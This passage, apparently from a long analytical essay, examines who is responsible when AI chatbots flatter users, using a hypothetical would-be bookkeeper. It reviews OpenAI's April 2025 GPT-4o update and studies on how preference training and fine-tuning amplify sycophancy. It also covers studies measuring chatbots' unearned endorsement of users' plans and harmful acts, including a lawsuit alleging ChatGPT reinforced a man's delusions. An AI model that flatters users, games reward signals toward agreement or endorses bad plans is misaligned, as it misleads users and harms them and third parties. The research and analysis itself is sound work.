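Lee concludes that agreeable AI results from the accumulated choices of people who like agreement, which helps the case for the companies. Some people do choose flattery knowingly. In a clear example from *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, one user told Caddy (2026) that they found their chatbot sycophantic "but it gives me dopamine hits".

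The would-be bookkeeper may have agreed to much less. Consent covers what a person understands they are getting. Someone who enjoys a friendly tone but assumes the chatbot would still mention a serious problem has consented only to the tone. A chatbot's memory, speed, style and judgement also come as a package, so choosing one doesn't show that a person wanted every part of it.

This distinction would matter little if companies could not supply warmth without flattery, but they can at least try. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used one chatbot that agreed with people and another that stayed neutral, and some experiments added a third that challenged people. All the chatbots had the same instructions on tone and conversational style.

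People may still experience disagreement as coldness. In two studies by Naveed and Fain, about 400 participants discussed policy questions with a chatbot or got its feedback on emails they had written. They rated the version that held its ground as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it had been instructed to be respectful. They rated neither of the two versions instructed to flatter higher than the ordinary model. The milder of these two could still point out mistakes if it first acknowledged the user's view, so a company might keep its users happy with gentle candour. However, each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed modest differences.

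What people want also depends on why they are asking. Lee describes an experiment by Braeden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot validated them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to return, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more. A person has good reason to prefer validation when they want comfort after a bad day at work, and a challenge when they are deciding whether to resign, even if they enjoy the challenge less.

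*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations with Claude and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with the potential to disempower them in ways they would regret. The paper suggests that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to what people want, or that people may have "a robust human desire to defer". If the second explanation is right, users would bear more of the responsibility, but we can't tell which is right from a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation.

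A user who turns up a chatbot's warmth setting consents only to warmth. The company could get clearer consent to flattery by asking for it. If ChatGPT had a setting labelled "encourage me and leave out the problems", a user who switched it on would have little ground for complaint.

Whatever setting a user chooses, other people have not consented to it. The would-be bookkeeper's spouse, for example, might own half of the $60,000 without ever having accepted the chatbot's flattery or its terms of use. The lawsuit that Collins and colleagues describe concerns a far worse harm. It alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a man's paranoid delusions about his mother before he killed her, and it calls her "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT". However responsible the man himself was, that would not answer a claim on her behalf.

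### Four comparisons

People often compare the chatbot with something more familiar, and the comparison most favourable to companies is with a flattering friend. We don't expect friends to pay for the failed businesses they encouraged, and we think it foolish to risk our savings on the word of someone who likes everything we do. But we have usually known a friend for years and know how much to discount their praise. A friend also doesn't sell encouragement to millions of people or have the means to test whether it is sound.

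Self-help books offer a reply to the argument that AI companies are responsible because their chatbots reach so many people. A bestseller that urges readers to follow their dreams will reach some who shouldn't, and few people would hold its author responsible for their losses. FIRE makes a similar argument about rap lyrics and television violence, and points out that courts have traditionally not made speakers pay damages when their words disturb a willing audience. However, a book's author doesn't know the reader's finances. The chatbot had the user's figures when it called this particular plan brilliant, which makes its reply more like advice than general encouragement.

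Critics of the companies may prefer to compare a chatbot to a casino, whose owner also profits from return visits and where some customers find it much harder than others to leave. The comparison is unfair to chatbot makers because a casino, unlike them, keeps the money its customers lose. But it is also too lenient on them, because gamblers know that the odds favour the house, whereas the would-be bookkeeper was asking for help in judging the plan's chances.

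Another comparison is to a car crash. A driver who speeds is responsible for the crash, and the manufacturer is responsible too if the brakes were defective. Manufacturers also have to plan for ordinary bad driving, which is one reason cars have seat belts. But brakes act directly on the car, while a chatbot affects the outcome only by influencing what its user believes. A faulty speedometer is a closer comparison. If it shows 40 miles an hour when the car is doing 60, the driver has chosen how hard to press the pedal but has relied on a wrong reading. The driver is still partly responsible, because they should notice that they are overtaking everyone else.

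### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

In the speedometer case, it would be odd to insist that only the driver or only the manufacturer is responsible. The law has rules for dividing a financial loss, and whatever one party doesn't pay, the other bears. If a court made the company pay $20,000 of the $60,000, the would-be bookkeeper would bear the other $40,000. But one party's blame doesn't reduce the other's. Suppose a council leaves a trench open and unlit, and a cyclist without lights rides into it. The cyclist's carelessness doesn't make the council any less careless, since the trench was just as dangerous to everyone else who used the road.

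Similarly, knowing that the would-be bookkeeper never called a restaurant doesn't help us judge whether the company tested its chatbot on bad business plans. One party's carelessness does not excuse the other's, and each is responsible for what they knew and could reasonably have done.

OpenAI's response to its flattering update of April 2025 fits this view. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote "We fell short" and promised to change its training. It also pointed users to custom instructions, which let them shape the chatbot's behaviour, and said that one default could not suit 500 million people a week. A company can consistently accept fault and give users more control, but it would be inconsistent to then treat the existence of a settings menu as a defence the next time.

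When responsibility is shared, each side can wait for the other to act. Specific duties reduce this danger. The company can find out whether its chatbot praises good and bad plans alike, correct that as far as it can, and tell users about any flattery that remains. The user can include the unfavourable facts, ask what is wrong with the plan, and check what nobody else can, such as whether any local restaurant wants a bookkeeper.

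### Expertise, vulnerability and stakes

The user's share of the blame should grow with their ability to judge the advice. The Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now* describes an executive whose lawyers warned that a plan would trigger lawsuits. He asked a chatbot, which gave him a step-by-step playbook, and a Delaware court later ruled that he had breached the contract. The executive already had professional advice and went looking for a different answer, though the article attributes the outcome to the difference between a professional and a machine. A first-time founder with nobody to consult deserves more sympathy. So may someone with 20 years of bookkeeping experience, who can judge the market well without knowing that chatbots overpraise people.

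Vulnerability reduces the user's blame, but it adds to the company's only if the company knew or should have known about it. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often seek out affirming replies for emotional support, and they argue that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be misguided. But the same people may be least able to discount praise for a risky plan. FIRE fears that companies will treat every user as fragile, and warns of capable adults being handled "as if they are on suicide watch". A company would do better to respond to signs in the conversation, such as a user saying that they have stopped sleeping and that the business is their last chance. With personalisation, the company may hold months of such signs, which gives it less excuse for missing them. But looking for them raises the worry about surveillance again.

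Both the user and the company should take more care when the stakes are higher, so higher stakes don't by themselves move responsibility from one to the other. A user who wants an opinion on a $50 logo needn't check the answer, and the company needn't worry much if the chatbot is a little too enthusiastic. When a user proposes to give up a salary and live on $60,000, they have every reason to make some phone calls, and the chatbot has the figures it needs to recognise a serious decision. Both sides should also take more care when a decision is hard to reverse. If praise for a plan to sign up two restaurants in the evenings proved wrong, the would-be bookkeeper would lose a few weekends, while praise for resigning could lead them to lose a job they might not get back.

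## Whether the flattery comes from choices companies make

If flattery were an unavoidable side effect of building chatbots, companies could only warn people about it. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT is the best-documented test of whether companies' choices cause it, because OpenAI published an account of its mistakes and employees described the same events to reporters.

### The April 2025 update

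ChatGPT then ran by default on a model called GPT-4o. To improve it, engineers trained many candidate versions in slightly different ways. OpenAI says the update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

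OpenAI gave the best-scoring candidate versions of ChatGPT to some of its users in an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the standout was a version called HH internally. For their New York Times investigation, they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, four of whom said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

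HH did worse in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it feels. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some felt the model was "slightly off". OpenAI is more to blame if it released a model that staff had called sycophantic than if it ignored a vague unease.

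OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI trusted HH's good scores over the testers' impressions and finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

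By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, it called the launch "the wrong call" and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests looked good.

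The older version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, also flattered users. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too "sycophant-y", and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Nobody has shown that OpenAI intended HH to flatter people. But if the company knew about GG's flattery when it chose that version, it accepted some flattery in exchange for better performance elsewhere.

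Some well-respected people in AI believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and backed down only because users objected. Lambert (2025) disagrees in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, calling the episode a simple error of training and evaluation. Lambert thinks OpenAI trained a model to predict users' clicks, and that ChatGPT then learned to score well on this model because that was easier than satisfying the other reward signals. Lambert also talked to leading people who train chatbots' behaviour at several companies, and reports that increasing retention "isn't remotely on their radar".

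OpenAI's product team did consider retention, however. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Both reports can be true, because the people who train a model may not be the ones who decide which version to release. OpenAI could have trained HH without considering retention and still have chosen it partly because it brought people back.

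### What human raters reward

OpenAI's account fits a simple explanation, which is that chatbots flatter because companies train them on what people like, and people like flattery. If so, users as a group have asked for the flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested part of this explanation using three public collections of human ratings. They picked out conversations in which the user made a claim, and an AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They then compared the answers people preferred with the alternatives.

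| Collection | Who did the rating | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

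Raters had a weak preference for agreeable answers, and much of it was harmless. The cases most like the bookkeeping plan are claims about the user's own actions and work. When such a claim was valid, the gaps were 15.1, 11.5 and 3.1 points in the order of the table, so raters favoured validation most when it was warranted. When nobody could verify the claim, the gaps were 8.6, 7.9 and −1.5 points. In the first two collections, raters still leaned towards validating people whose claims about themselves might have been wrong.

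The gap was 23.4 points when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, compared with −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena was also about twice as strong in high-stakes conversations as in low-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it was much weaker when the stakes were high.

These differences suggest that how much flattery people appear to want depends on whom the company asks, which conversations it shows them and what it tells them to judge. The company makes all three decisions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified approval could teach a model to flatter. If most of the users in a collection of conversations are right, a model trained on it may learn that agreeing earns a reward, and then agree with users who are wrong. They did not train any models on the ratings, so they could not measure how much flattery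 would result.

### How training can enlarge a slight preference

A weak preference in the ratings can still produce a strong habit in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics. Take the would-be bookkeeper's claim that the savings will last two years. Suppose that a chatbot accepts the claim in half of its draft replies and corrects it in the other half, and that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 60% of the time, or by odds of 3 to 2. The preference model turns those odds into a higher reward for agreeing. In its idealised form, preference training then changes how often the chatbot gives each reply:

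new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the company pushes the chatbot towards high rewards. In this simplified case, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by 1.5 to the power of β. If β is 1, the chatbot will agree 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. If β is 4, it will agree about 84% of the time, although that preference has not changed. The result also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before training. With the same β of 4, a chatbot that had accepted the claim in 1% of its drafts would accept it in about 5% after training.

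The same process can also make a chatbot less sycophantic, if replies that correct the user earn higher rewards. To test which happens in practice, Shapira and colleagues added users' mistaken beliefs to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models, which serve the same purpose as a preference model, gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several new replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they generated more replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score and fell on the others.

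They also suspect that ratings are more biased when the person who asked the question rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, making a similar point. This is still a conjecture, but if it is right, thumbs-up clicks are an especially risky signal, because the person clicking is always the one whose plan the chatbot has just praised.

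However, preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On three benchmarks, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. We would expect roughly this pattern if rewards favour agreement on some questions and correction on others.

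Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. In all three models, the four datasets most strongly associated with it came from supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn from example answers. The highest-scoring data tended to be subjective and to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that attributing sycophancy to preference training tends to put the blame on users' tastes, whereas developers choose the examples for fine-tuning.

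The evidence does not fully rule out human raters as a cause. More advanced models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a sizable portion of the small models' fine-tuning examples and might have passed on a bias towards agreement. Larger commercial models may also behave differently. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* adds that researchers disagree about which stage causes sycophancy partly because of how they measure it. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects, but that depends both on how strongly the objection affects the model and on how firmly the model held its original answer. Later training mostly changes how firmly the model holds that answer.

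Whether the flattery starts in fine-tuning or in preference training doesn't matter much for responsibility, because the company shapes both. It chooses the fine-tuning examples, and it collects the preference ratings and decides how heavily to use them.

### Flattery that no user asked for

The rubrics AI graders use to score answers are another possible source of flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable values, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI grader favour sycophantic answers. They had Claude Opus write a rubric for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". The social harmony rubric included an instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that suppressed it by prioritising its opposite.

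They then trained copies of a small Llama model under each rubric. On average, models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test messages, compared with 36.93% for models trained to suppress it, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values, grew during training, and was widest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. But a neutral rubric produced a rate of 37.89%, so stressing a value added only about two points. When the researchers chose 20 values at random instead, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. Well-meant instructions can therefore cause flattery, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do so in commercial products.

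The largest effect in the study came from personalisation. The researchers sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase probably came from the profile matching the user, not from the extra text. The effect shrank to 2.42 points when a long conversation about science and maths separated the profile from the message.

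The profiles were synthetic and the messages deliberately difficult, so real users may see smaller effects. OpenAI said after the April 2025 update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Still, a chatbot may be more likely to endorse the would-be bookkeeper's resignation if its stored profile includes years of complaints about the boss. The user may have welcomed the memory feature, but the company decides what goes into the profile and whether to use it for a question like this one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently or leaving them out when a question calls for correction.

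All this weakens the claim that users asked for flattery but doesn't refute it. People in two of the three rating collections leaned towards validation, and OpenAI's test users liked HH. But within days of the full release, many of ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it. They may have been unusual, or praise may be pleasant at first but grating by the tenth answer. Either way, the A/B test measured something narrower than what people wanted from the product. A rater who slightly prefers a supportive answer also hasn't asked the company to exaggerate that preference through training, and the would-be bookkeeper may never have rated an answer.

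### Why getting the facts right does not cure praise

Companies have worked hard to make chatbots accurate, but rewarding correct answers does not discourage flattery. If a company rewards its chatbot for working out that $60,000 will last 15 months, a measured reply with that figure gets full marks, and so does a reply that gives the same figure and calls the plan brilliant.

Yang and colleagues' results show the two behaviours moving apart during training. The scores for giving up correct answers come from SycEval, and those for flattering advice from ELEPHANT:

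| Model | Gave up correct answers: base model | After fine-tuning | Flattering advice: base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 41.2% | 76.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 52.9% | 83.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 47.5% | 74.5% |

All three models got better at defending correct answers and much worse at giving unflattering advice. The base models' scores are less reliable because they often produce garbled replies. A later stage of OLMo 3's training rewarded answers that a program could check, and afterwards the model sided with users' opinions 93.5% of the time, up from 81.8%. The same stage barely changed OLMo 3's score for flattering advice, and it had a much smaller effect on how often Tülu 3 sided with users' opinions.

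One possible explanation is how models represent these behaviours. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, which change from one layer of the network to the next. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* averaged these lists when a model agreed with a false claim and when it did not, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing sycophantic agreement. It found directions for praise and for agreement with true claims in the same way, then measured how similar the directions were on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for agreement with false claims and with true ones scored about 0.99 in the early layers, but only about 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise scored below 0.2 against both kinds of agreement in every layer.

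The researchers then added these directions to the model's internal numbers while it was writing. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims but barely changed how much it praised people. Adding the direction for praise increased praise but had little effect on agreement. A company could therefore stop its chatbot from accepting false claims and leave its compliments mostly unchanged. However, the experiments used simple sums and facts, and did not distinguish deserved praise from undeserved praise. They show that agreement and praise can change independently, but not that they always will in ordinary training.

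Several of the same researchers later measured undeserved praise directly in *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026). They counted praise as excessive when it went beyond what the quality of a contribution and the person's expected ability would justify. For example, a five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who solves it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised people excessively in 0.3% of its answers on chemistry and 1.3% on economics, but in 41.9% on moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its answers on moral reasoning. Two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with the researchers about which praise was excessive, so the exact percentages depend on who is judging. But that disagreement can't explain such a large difference between chemistry and moral reasoning. A business plan is more like a moral question than a chemistry question,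 because it has no answer key to check it against.

### Whether companies can do better

Anthropic has tried to reduce flattery in the advice people ask for about their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations in which people sought guidance. People also pushed back against Claude's advice more often when the subject was relationships. Anthropic thinks this pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral, especially when it has heard only one side of the story.

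Anthropic collected ways users pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and invented conversations based on them. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for the model. The same technique produced flattery in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, so the result depends heavily on the grading rubric.

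Anthropic tested its new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This made it harder to change course, because models tend to stay consistent within a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved in other areas. In one conversation, a user wanted validation for their writing and eventually asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on it. An older model flattered the user, while a new one, Mythos Preview, replied that it did not have enough information to judge.

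Anthropic says that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. If Opus 4.6 was among the models whose failures Anthropic used to choose the test conversations, the test was bound to be difficult for it, and almost any successor would have looked better. The graders were also Claude models, which is another reason for caution. Even so, the improvement extended beyond relationships, which is encouraging for a user with a business plan.

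Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough that preference training leaves the model no more likely to agree than before. In the savings example, it would cancel the extra reward from the raters' 3-to-2 preference, and the chatbot would still accept the two-year claim in half of its replies. They prove that no other correction achieves this while staying as close to the result of ordinary preference training, so the company would lose as little as possible of that training's benefits.

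That solution has limits. The paper does not report training a chatbot with it, although it cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The solution needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply endorses a plan only through its tone or what it leaves out. It also applies to false beliefs, so using it for plans would require someone to decide what counts as unwarranted approval. It only stops preference training from adding more flattery, so if most of the flattery is already there after fine-tuning, as Yang and colleagues found, most of it would remain.

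Companies also have simpler options, such as choosing different raters, rewriting a rubric or withholding a profile. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on the same messages without any profile, the rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some companies had evidently built a model that seldom agreed inappropriately on this test, so the others can't easily argue that flattery is unavoidable.

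### Warmth and accuracy

A company may worry that making a chatbot less flattering will also make it less friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found some support for this. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. The warmer models' error rates on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The difference was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and it was also unusually large when users said they were sad.

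Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style, and these models mostly stayed as accurate as the originals or improved. So the warmth itself probably caused the loss of accuracy, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. Asking a model to be warm in its system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect. The researchers do not claim that every way of making a chatbot warm makes it less accurate, and they suggest training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

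*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a reply to earlier research, found that a chatbot's accuracy depends on when it is warm. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73.2% to 62.0% when it was instructed to be warm all the time. When it was instructed to be empathetic selectively, it achieved its best score on those questions and stayed within about one point of its usual score in maths. But even with the most successful instructions, the model was still sycophantic 89.0% of the time on the test used.

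A reply can be warm without flattering the user, but it is difficult to train a chatbot to choose the right ending. For *FIGS* (2026), researchers created 50 pairs of replies to people who wanted advice or support. Both replies in a pair opened with the same sympathetic words, but one reached a justified conclusion and the other simply agreed with the user. The would-be bookkeeper, for example, could read the same kind words about ambition before being told either to resign now or to find two customers first.

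### What candour can cost

A company can also go too far and build a chatbot that won't change its assessment. Suppose the would-be bookkeeper answers the measured reply by saying that eight restaurants have already signed contracts. The chatbot should reconsider, because this is new evidence and not mere insistence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that, across a range of models, those that gave in less to users also tended to make less use of good information. Instructions against sycophancy had a similar drawback. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that the trade-off often remained even when researchers trained a model to resist pressure and still use good information, possibly because yielding to pressure and responding to evidence use overlapping parts of the network.

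The trade-off between candor and openness to evidence may be smaller for models that can reason for longer. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), giving in to the user and correcting a real mistake behave like a single tendency when a model has to stop before it has finished reasoning. With longer replies, they behave as separate tendencies, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A company might therefore get both qualities by letting its chatbot reason for longer, though longer answers cost more to produce.

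Common measures of sycophancy can miss overcorrection. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main score does not count needless criticism of a valid claim as a failure, and Vennemeyer and colleagues' score does not penalise a chatbot for giving too little praise. A chatbot that attacked every business plan would do very well on both. If a company trained its model to improve such scores and checked nothing else, the model could discourage the person with eight signed contracts.

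A company that makes its chatbot more candid may also lose users. After some people found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Any loss of users falls on the company, while much of the benefit of candor goes to people who avoid a bad decision and may never know that the chatbot helped.

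## How often chatbots approve users' plans, and what that does to decisions

The harm flattery does depends on how often chatbots give unearned approval and on what people do after reading it. Researchers have studied this most closely for quarrels between people. The evidence on careers, investments and business plans is more limited, and some of it is reassuring.

### Approval compared with human advice

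Cheng and colleagues compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other seven were from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, whose weights anyone can download.

The action endorsement rate is the share of replies that approve of what the user has done or plans to do, counting only replies that explicitly approve or disapprove. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to resign, and it encourages 30, discourages 10, and gives the other 60 a list of things to consider. Its action endorsement rate is 75% (30 out of 40), because the measure ignores the 60 replies that took no side.

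| What users described | Number of cases | Human rate | Models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher than humans |
| Conflicts posted on Reddit, where voters had decided that the poster was in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
| Potentially harmful acts, such as lying about when one sent a document | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

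The paper's main finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since the three results in the table average about 49 and the charts label each model with its difference from the human rate. If so, when the models took a side on actions in the open-ended requests, they endorsed about 87% of them.

The chatbots usually didn't take a side. The typical model gave an explicit verdict on 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and on 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. It endorsed 47% of the harmful acts it gave a verdict on, which is roughly one in ten of all the harmful acts. That is still a lot of approval for acts such as forging signatures, but far less than "47%" suggests. The replies that took no side may still have done harm. When the researchers tried writing neutral replies for their experiments, people often read them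 as approval.

The requests for advice also show only that models approve more than people do, and some of the plans they approved may have been good. The Reddit posts are better evidence of sycophancy because voters had agreed that the poster had behaved badly. Some approval of these posts doesn't prove a bias towards the user, since a model that misjudged conflicts at random would also side with some posters who were in the wrong. But random mistakes would have to be very common to explain an approval rate of 51%. The models did not endorse the poster's actions in the remaining cases, so they can withhold approval.

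### How often Claude flatters people who want guidance

Anthropic's April 2026 study used real conversations, which makes it more informative about ordinary use. The company sampled about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April, each from a different user, and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. Of these 38,000 or so conversations, 26% (nearly 10,000) were about careers and 11% (about 4,000) were about personal finance. The sample covers only a small part of one company's traffic.

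An automatic grader looked for sycophancy in each conversation. The overall rate was low, at 9%, but Anthropic singled out spirituality, at 38%, and relationships, at 25%, as exceptions. Anthropic's examples of what Claude should not do include telling someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

Careers and finance must therefore have had lower rates than relationships and spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, and ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reports that this was three times as many as spirituality. Together, the two subjects would account for about half of the sycophantic conversations, which would leave an average rate of about 5% for the remaining subjects, including careers and finance. Either of those two could be above or below that average, but this is some evidence that Claude flatters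 people less about their jobs and savings than about their partners.

Claude flattered users in 18% of conversations where they pushed back and 9% of those where they did not. This doesn't prove that arguing caused the difference, because people may argue most about questions on which a chatbot is already likely to give way. But Anthropic thinks pressure is part of the explanation. The would-be bookkeeper might get a measured reply at first, then a cheering one after objecting twice.

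ThePrint reports that Anthropic rated 80% of the financial questions as high-stakes or extremely high-stakes, which makes a rate of 5% matter more than it would for trivial questions. Claude acknowledged its limitations in 47% of all guidance conversations, and in 72% of those with very high stakes. ThePrint claims in its subheading that Claude "often validates user views in legal, health and financial queries", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures.

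Anthropic's 9% and the 49% from Cheng and colleagues measure different things, so they don't show that Claude flatters people a fifth as often as other chatbots. Anthropic counts undeserved approval as a share of all conversations, while Cheng and colleagues count all approval, deserved or not, as a share of replies that take a side. In the invented example of 100 people who ask about resigning, suppose that nine of the 30 who got encouragement had bad plans. By Anthropic's method, the chatbot would be sycophantic in 9% of the conversations. By the method of Cheng and colleagues, the same replies would give a rate of 75%, because 30 of the 40 replies that took a side were encouraging.

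The two studies also used different material. Two of Cheng and colleagues' three collections cover bad or questionable behaviour, whereas most people who consult Claude have presumably done nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues also tested older models, such as GPT-4o. Anthropic studied only its own chatbot and used another Claude model to grade the responses, so its figure is weak evidence about other companies' products.

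### What one flattering conversation changes

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit in which voters had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the voters. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot. Some used a chatbot that endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do, and others used one that disapproved.

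| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got approval with people who got disapproval. Effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. In the live chat, the two groups differed on seven-point scales by about one point for being in the right and half a point for repairing the relationship. The difference was clearer in the messages participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

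People rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also reported slightly more trust in the chatbot and, in the live chat, were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Approval swayed people just as much when the reply was labelled as coming from an AI, and just as much in a machine-like tone as in a warm one. A company therefore can't assume that telling users they are talking to an AI, or using a cooler tone, will protect them from flattery.

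These experiments support the claim that flattery can distort judgement, but every participant got either approval or disapproval, and nobody thought the matter over alone. The differences could therefore have arisen because approval made people surer of themselves, because criticism made them less sure, or both. The distinction matters in the bookkeeping case because many people would hold a company more responsible if its chatbot talked someone into resigning than if it merely failed to talk them out of it.

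It is also unclear how far the results apply to decisions about careers and money. A person who feels in the right about a quarrel may never see evidence that they were wrong, while the would-be bookkeeper can see the bank balance falling. However, people can be as attached to a plan as to their side of an argument. Cheng and colleagues mostly measured what people intended to do, and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

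### A flattering chatbot that improved decisions

The strongest evidence against the worry about flattery comes from an experiment that included people who decided alone. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some decisions, such as working out a tax bill, had a correct answer, while others depended on what the person wanted. In one, participants divided money between a savings account and a real investment fund, and would receive whatever their money was worth a year later.

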